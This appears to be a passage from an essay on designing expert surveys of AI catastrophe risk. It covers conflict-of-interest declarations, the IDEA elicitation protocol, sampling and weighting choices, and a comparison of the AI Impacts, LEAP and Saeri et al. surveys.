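In 2007, EFSA described a system in which experts declared their interests every year and also for specific matters. It called intellectual interests "indispensable" to the quality and balance of its scientific work, because people who know a subject well usually have opinions about it. EFSA has since changed its rules, and most of the 2014 version lapsed in June 2018, according to its *Decision on Declarations of Interests of 2014* (2014).

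A long-running AI panel would need both kinds of declaration. Jacob Coxon went from building AI to campaigning on its risks in a day, so a form from the previous year would have put him in the wrong group. An economist with no stake in most questions might own shares in a company whose next model is the subject of one of them.

### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Separating roles doesn't stop evaluators from deferring to a famous colleague. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues tested in their forecasting competition, reduces the pressure to defer by having experts estimate twice.

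1. Experts research the question and answer it alone.
2. They see one another's answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means.
3. Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, using equal or unequal weights.

When the question asks for a probability, experts give a lower and an upper bound before their best estimate. If they gave the best estimate first, they might set the bounds too close to it.

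Delphi has no open discussion, which protects participants from social pressure but makes it harder to discover that two of them have read a question differently. Hanea and colleagues also point out that answers can converge over several Delphi rounds without becoming more accurate. IDEA isn't designed to produce agreement, so decision-makers can see how much participants still disagree.

The private second estimate would be particularly useful for campaigners. Someone who has argued for 30% in front of allies could lower their estimate to 15% without the allies finding out. This would remove one reason for strategic reporting, but it would not reduce self-persuasion.

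### Should campaigners give estimates?

The main argument for keeping campaigners on a panel is that they may know the most about AI safety. Many of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little about it, so a panel without campaigners might reject arguments its members had never properly considered. Excluding builders as well would remove the people who have used unreleased models.

The main argument for excluding campaigners is that a stake can change an expert's judgement quickly. In Murrie's study, one short meeting with a lawyer was enough to change forensic experts' judgements, and many campaigners have spent years on one side. Organisers can also change a panel's average by inviting more campaigners.

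Surveys could address much of both arguments by having campaigners and builders present their evidence to evaluators, who would question them and then make the estimates. The panel would lose little knowledge if experts can explain what they know in a workshop, but more if their judgement depends on years of experience that they can't put into words.

Choosing the evaluators is harder for AI than for earthquakes. If organisers accept only people who have never taken a public position on AI risk, they may select people who thought the subject too far-fetched to discuss. Organisers should therefore collect the proponents' private estimates and publish them next to the evaluators'. Readers could then see whether the evaluators moved towards either side after hearing both.

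### A design for the next survey

A survey of AI catastrophe could combine these procedures as follows:

1. Before contacting anyone, the organisers publish the questions, the rule that determines who is eligible and the method for combining answers. They also declare their own funding and public positions.
2. They invite everyone eligible, or a random sample, and accept no volunteers. They then offer a random sample of non-responders much more money to answer the main question alone.
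3. Respondents privately estimate the probability of one event by one date, such as AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period that ends before 2101.
4. They answer about 15 seed questions, including some about safety failures, with equal numbers of questions whose high answers would support each side.
5. They then declare their employer, their main sources of income, any shares in AI companies and any public position on AI risk, including which side they argue for and how often.
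6. A smaller panel of evaluators hears proponents from both sides and estimates the probability before and after, as in IDEA.
7. The organisers publish the results for each role, with the number of people in each.

The declarations should come after the estimates, because a question about shares could remind builders of what they stand to lose. The declarations should ask for facts rather than whether respondents feel biased, since the experts Murrie studied mostly thought that other people were the ones vulnerable to bias.

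The organisers should register the weighting rule before they see any answers. If campaigners averaged 25%, builders 10% and other experts 5%, an analyst who chose the weights afterwards could produce any combined estimate between 5% and 25% and defend it with a plausible reason. A simple rule would give each person equal weight within their role and exclude only those whose answers to the seed questions were extremely badly calibrated.

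### Why the mix of respondents matters

Using the same invented averages, the table shows two surveys in which each group gives identical answers.

| Group | Mean estimate | Share of Survey A | Share of Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Builders | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Others | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| **Pooled mean** | – | **16.25%** | **9.25%** |

The pooled mean is seven percentage points higher in Survey A only because more campaigners took part in it. If A and B were the same survey run in successive years, a newspaper could report that experts had become much less worried, even though nobody had changed their mind.

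Publishing each group's average lets readers weight the groups as they think appropriate. Organisers could instead decide in advance how much each group counts. If each counted for a third, both surveys would give 13.3%. But nobody knows what share of AI experts campaign, and no weighting is obviously right.

The groups also need to be narrow enough that their averages don't hide opposing views. For example, campaigners could average 25% because half of them argue for more concern and average 45%, while the other half argue for less and average 5%. People who both build AI and campaign on it should form a separate group, because including them in either group would make it harder to compare builders with campaigners.

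The mix of respondents changes in real surveys too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, policy professionals made up 21% of the original list of 1,773 people but 34% of the 280 participants in its breakdown by profession. The share of industry professionals fell from 32% to 20%. The institute reweights answers to match the observable characteristics of the people on the original list, and found that this didn't change its main conclusions. To reweight for campaigning, it would need to know who on the original list campaigned, including those who never replied.

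### How three surveys measure up

The table compares AI Impacts' 2023 survey, LEAP and a study by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT with the main parts of this design. That study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a three-round Delphi process with 272 experts.

| Feature | AI Impacts | LEAP | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
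| Declared interests | Type of employer, but no breakdown by shares or campaigning | Main affiliation, but no breakdown by shares or campaigning | General statement that some experts may have interests |
| Sampling frame | All contactable authors from six venues | Defined list, later expanded, plus referrals | Invitations, referrals, outreach and self-nomination |
| Non-responders | Reminders and a comparison of public information | Reweighting by observable characteristics | Response rate known for two of four recruitment channels |
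| Event and deadline | Several versions, one with a deadline | Precise in most questions | Five-year deadline, but many kinds of harm |
| Private answers | Yes, one round | Yes, repeated surveys | Yes, with anonymous feedback between rounds |
| Seed questions | No scoring of respondents | Yes, mostly about AI progress | None |
| Weighting | Equal | Adjusted to match the original list | Equal among those who rated a risk |
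| Results by role | Industry and academia | Four professions for AI progress, but one median for catastrophe | Combined results only |

Each survey has a different strength. AI Impacts has the clearest sampling frame, LEAP has questions that can be scored, and Saeri and colleagues let experts revise their answers in private. None of the three surveys gives separate estimates for campaigners.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only combined results limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity does reduce the pressure to please an employer, and averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most of the panel shares, and readers can't look for one if they see only the combined results.

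This matters more because of how the researchers recruited their 272 experts. They invited 826 people through their own database and referrals, and 163 completed the survey. Up to 109 of the experts (40%) therefore came through a public self-nomination form or outreach by professional networks. The researchers warn that experts who nominate themselves may be more concerned than others. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks.

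Another weakness is the definition of catastrophe, which combines deaths, financial losses and intangible harms. After a pilot, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither category. They accept that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below their benchmark of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

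### When a share of votes became a probability

LEAP defines its questions the most carefully of the three, but its organisers still misreported the answers to one. The November 2025 version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented experts' forecasts of how the panel would vote in 2030 as their probabilities of slow or rapid AI progress.

Two people can forecast the same share of votes while holding very different beliefs:

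| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 20% | 5% |
| Expected vote for "rapid" if it happens | 80% | 100% |
| Expected vote for "rapid" if it doesn't | 10% | 20% |
| **Average expected vote for "rapid"** | **24%** | **24%** |

Expert A's average is 0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 10 = 24, and Expert B's is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24. Because both give the same answer, nobody could tell that Expert A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Expert B does.

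The institute later corrected the description, but this did not fix the data, because some respondents may have made the same mistake as the organisers and given their own probability.

The institute sensibly asked about votes, because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts. A better survey would ask for both the share of votes, to score forecasts, and the direct probability, to learn what experts believe. Organisers could catch similar mistakes by asking a few test respondents to explain in their own words what their number means, as AI Impacts does when it tests questions.

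### Costs and objections

The full design would take much more of experts' time. Adding 15 seed questions at two minutes each would lengthen AI Impacts' survey from about 15 minutes to about 45, close to the 44 minutes that LEAP's median expert spends on each survey. LEAP pays its panellists, partly according to their accuracy, but thousands of researchers might not agree to that much work. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 experts didn't finish all three rounds. A sensible compromise would be to ask everyone for the main estimate and the declarations, and invite only a random sample to answer seed questions or join the evaluators.

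Following up non-responders properly is expensive too. AI Impacts says its $50 payments cost about $100,000 in total. Offering $500 each to 500 people who ignored the first invitation could cost up to $250,000, though a smaller sample would still reveal a large difference in opinion between them and those who responded.

Questions about income and shares could also lower the response rate, especially among industry staff, who were already less likely to answer AI Impacts' survey. Organisers could ask for broad ranges, such as more or less than $100,000 in shares, and let people decline to answer. They could also mention these questions in only half of the invitations, chosen at random. If fewer industry staff replied to that half, the organisers could estimate from the difference how many the questions had put off.

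People could try to manipulate the survey's results. Suppose 100 experts give an average of 5%, and a campaign persuades 20 supporters to nominate themselves and answer 50%. The average would rise to 12.5%. A fixed list of invitees prevents people from nominating themselves, but it can't stop those on the list from agreeing to exaggerate, or from hiding their interests to become evaluators. Organisers can check public statements and employers fairly easily, but they usually can't check shareholdings.

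A more serious objection is that opponents will use declarations to dismiss people. *Exposed* (2011), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that 11 of the 20 experts on the European Food Safety Authority's food additives panel had a conflict of interest under an international definition. That count doesn't show that any of the 11 gave bad advice. But the report also said that four panel members had failed to declare work with a body funded by the food industry, which readers of the panel's opinions would reasonably want to know about.

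People who survey experts on AI risk can reduce the danger of identifying respondents by publishing declarations of interest by group, not by name, and by merging any group of fewer than about ten people with another. Evaluators are a harder case because there are few of them and their judgement matters most. Their names and interests should be public, as a judge's would be, but their individual estimates should stay private.
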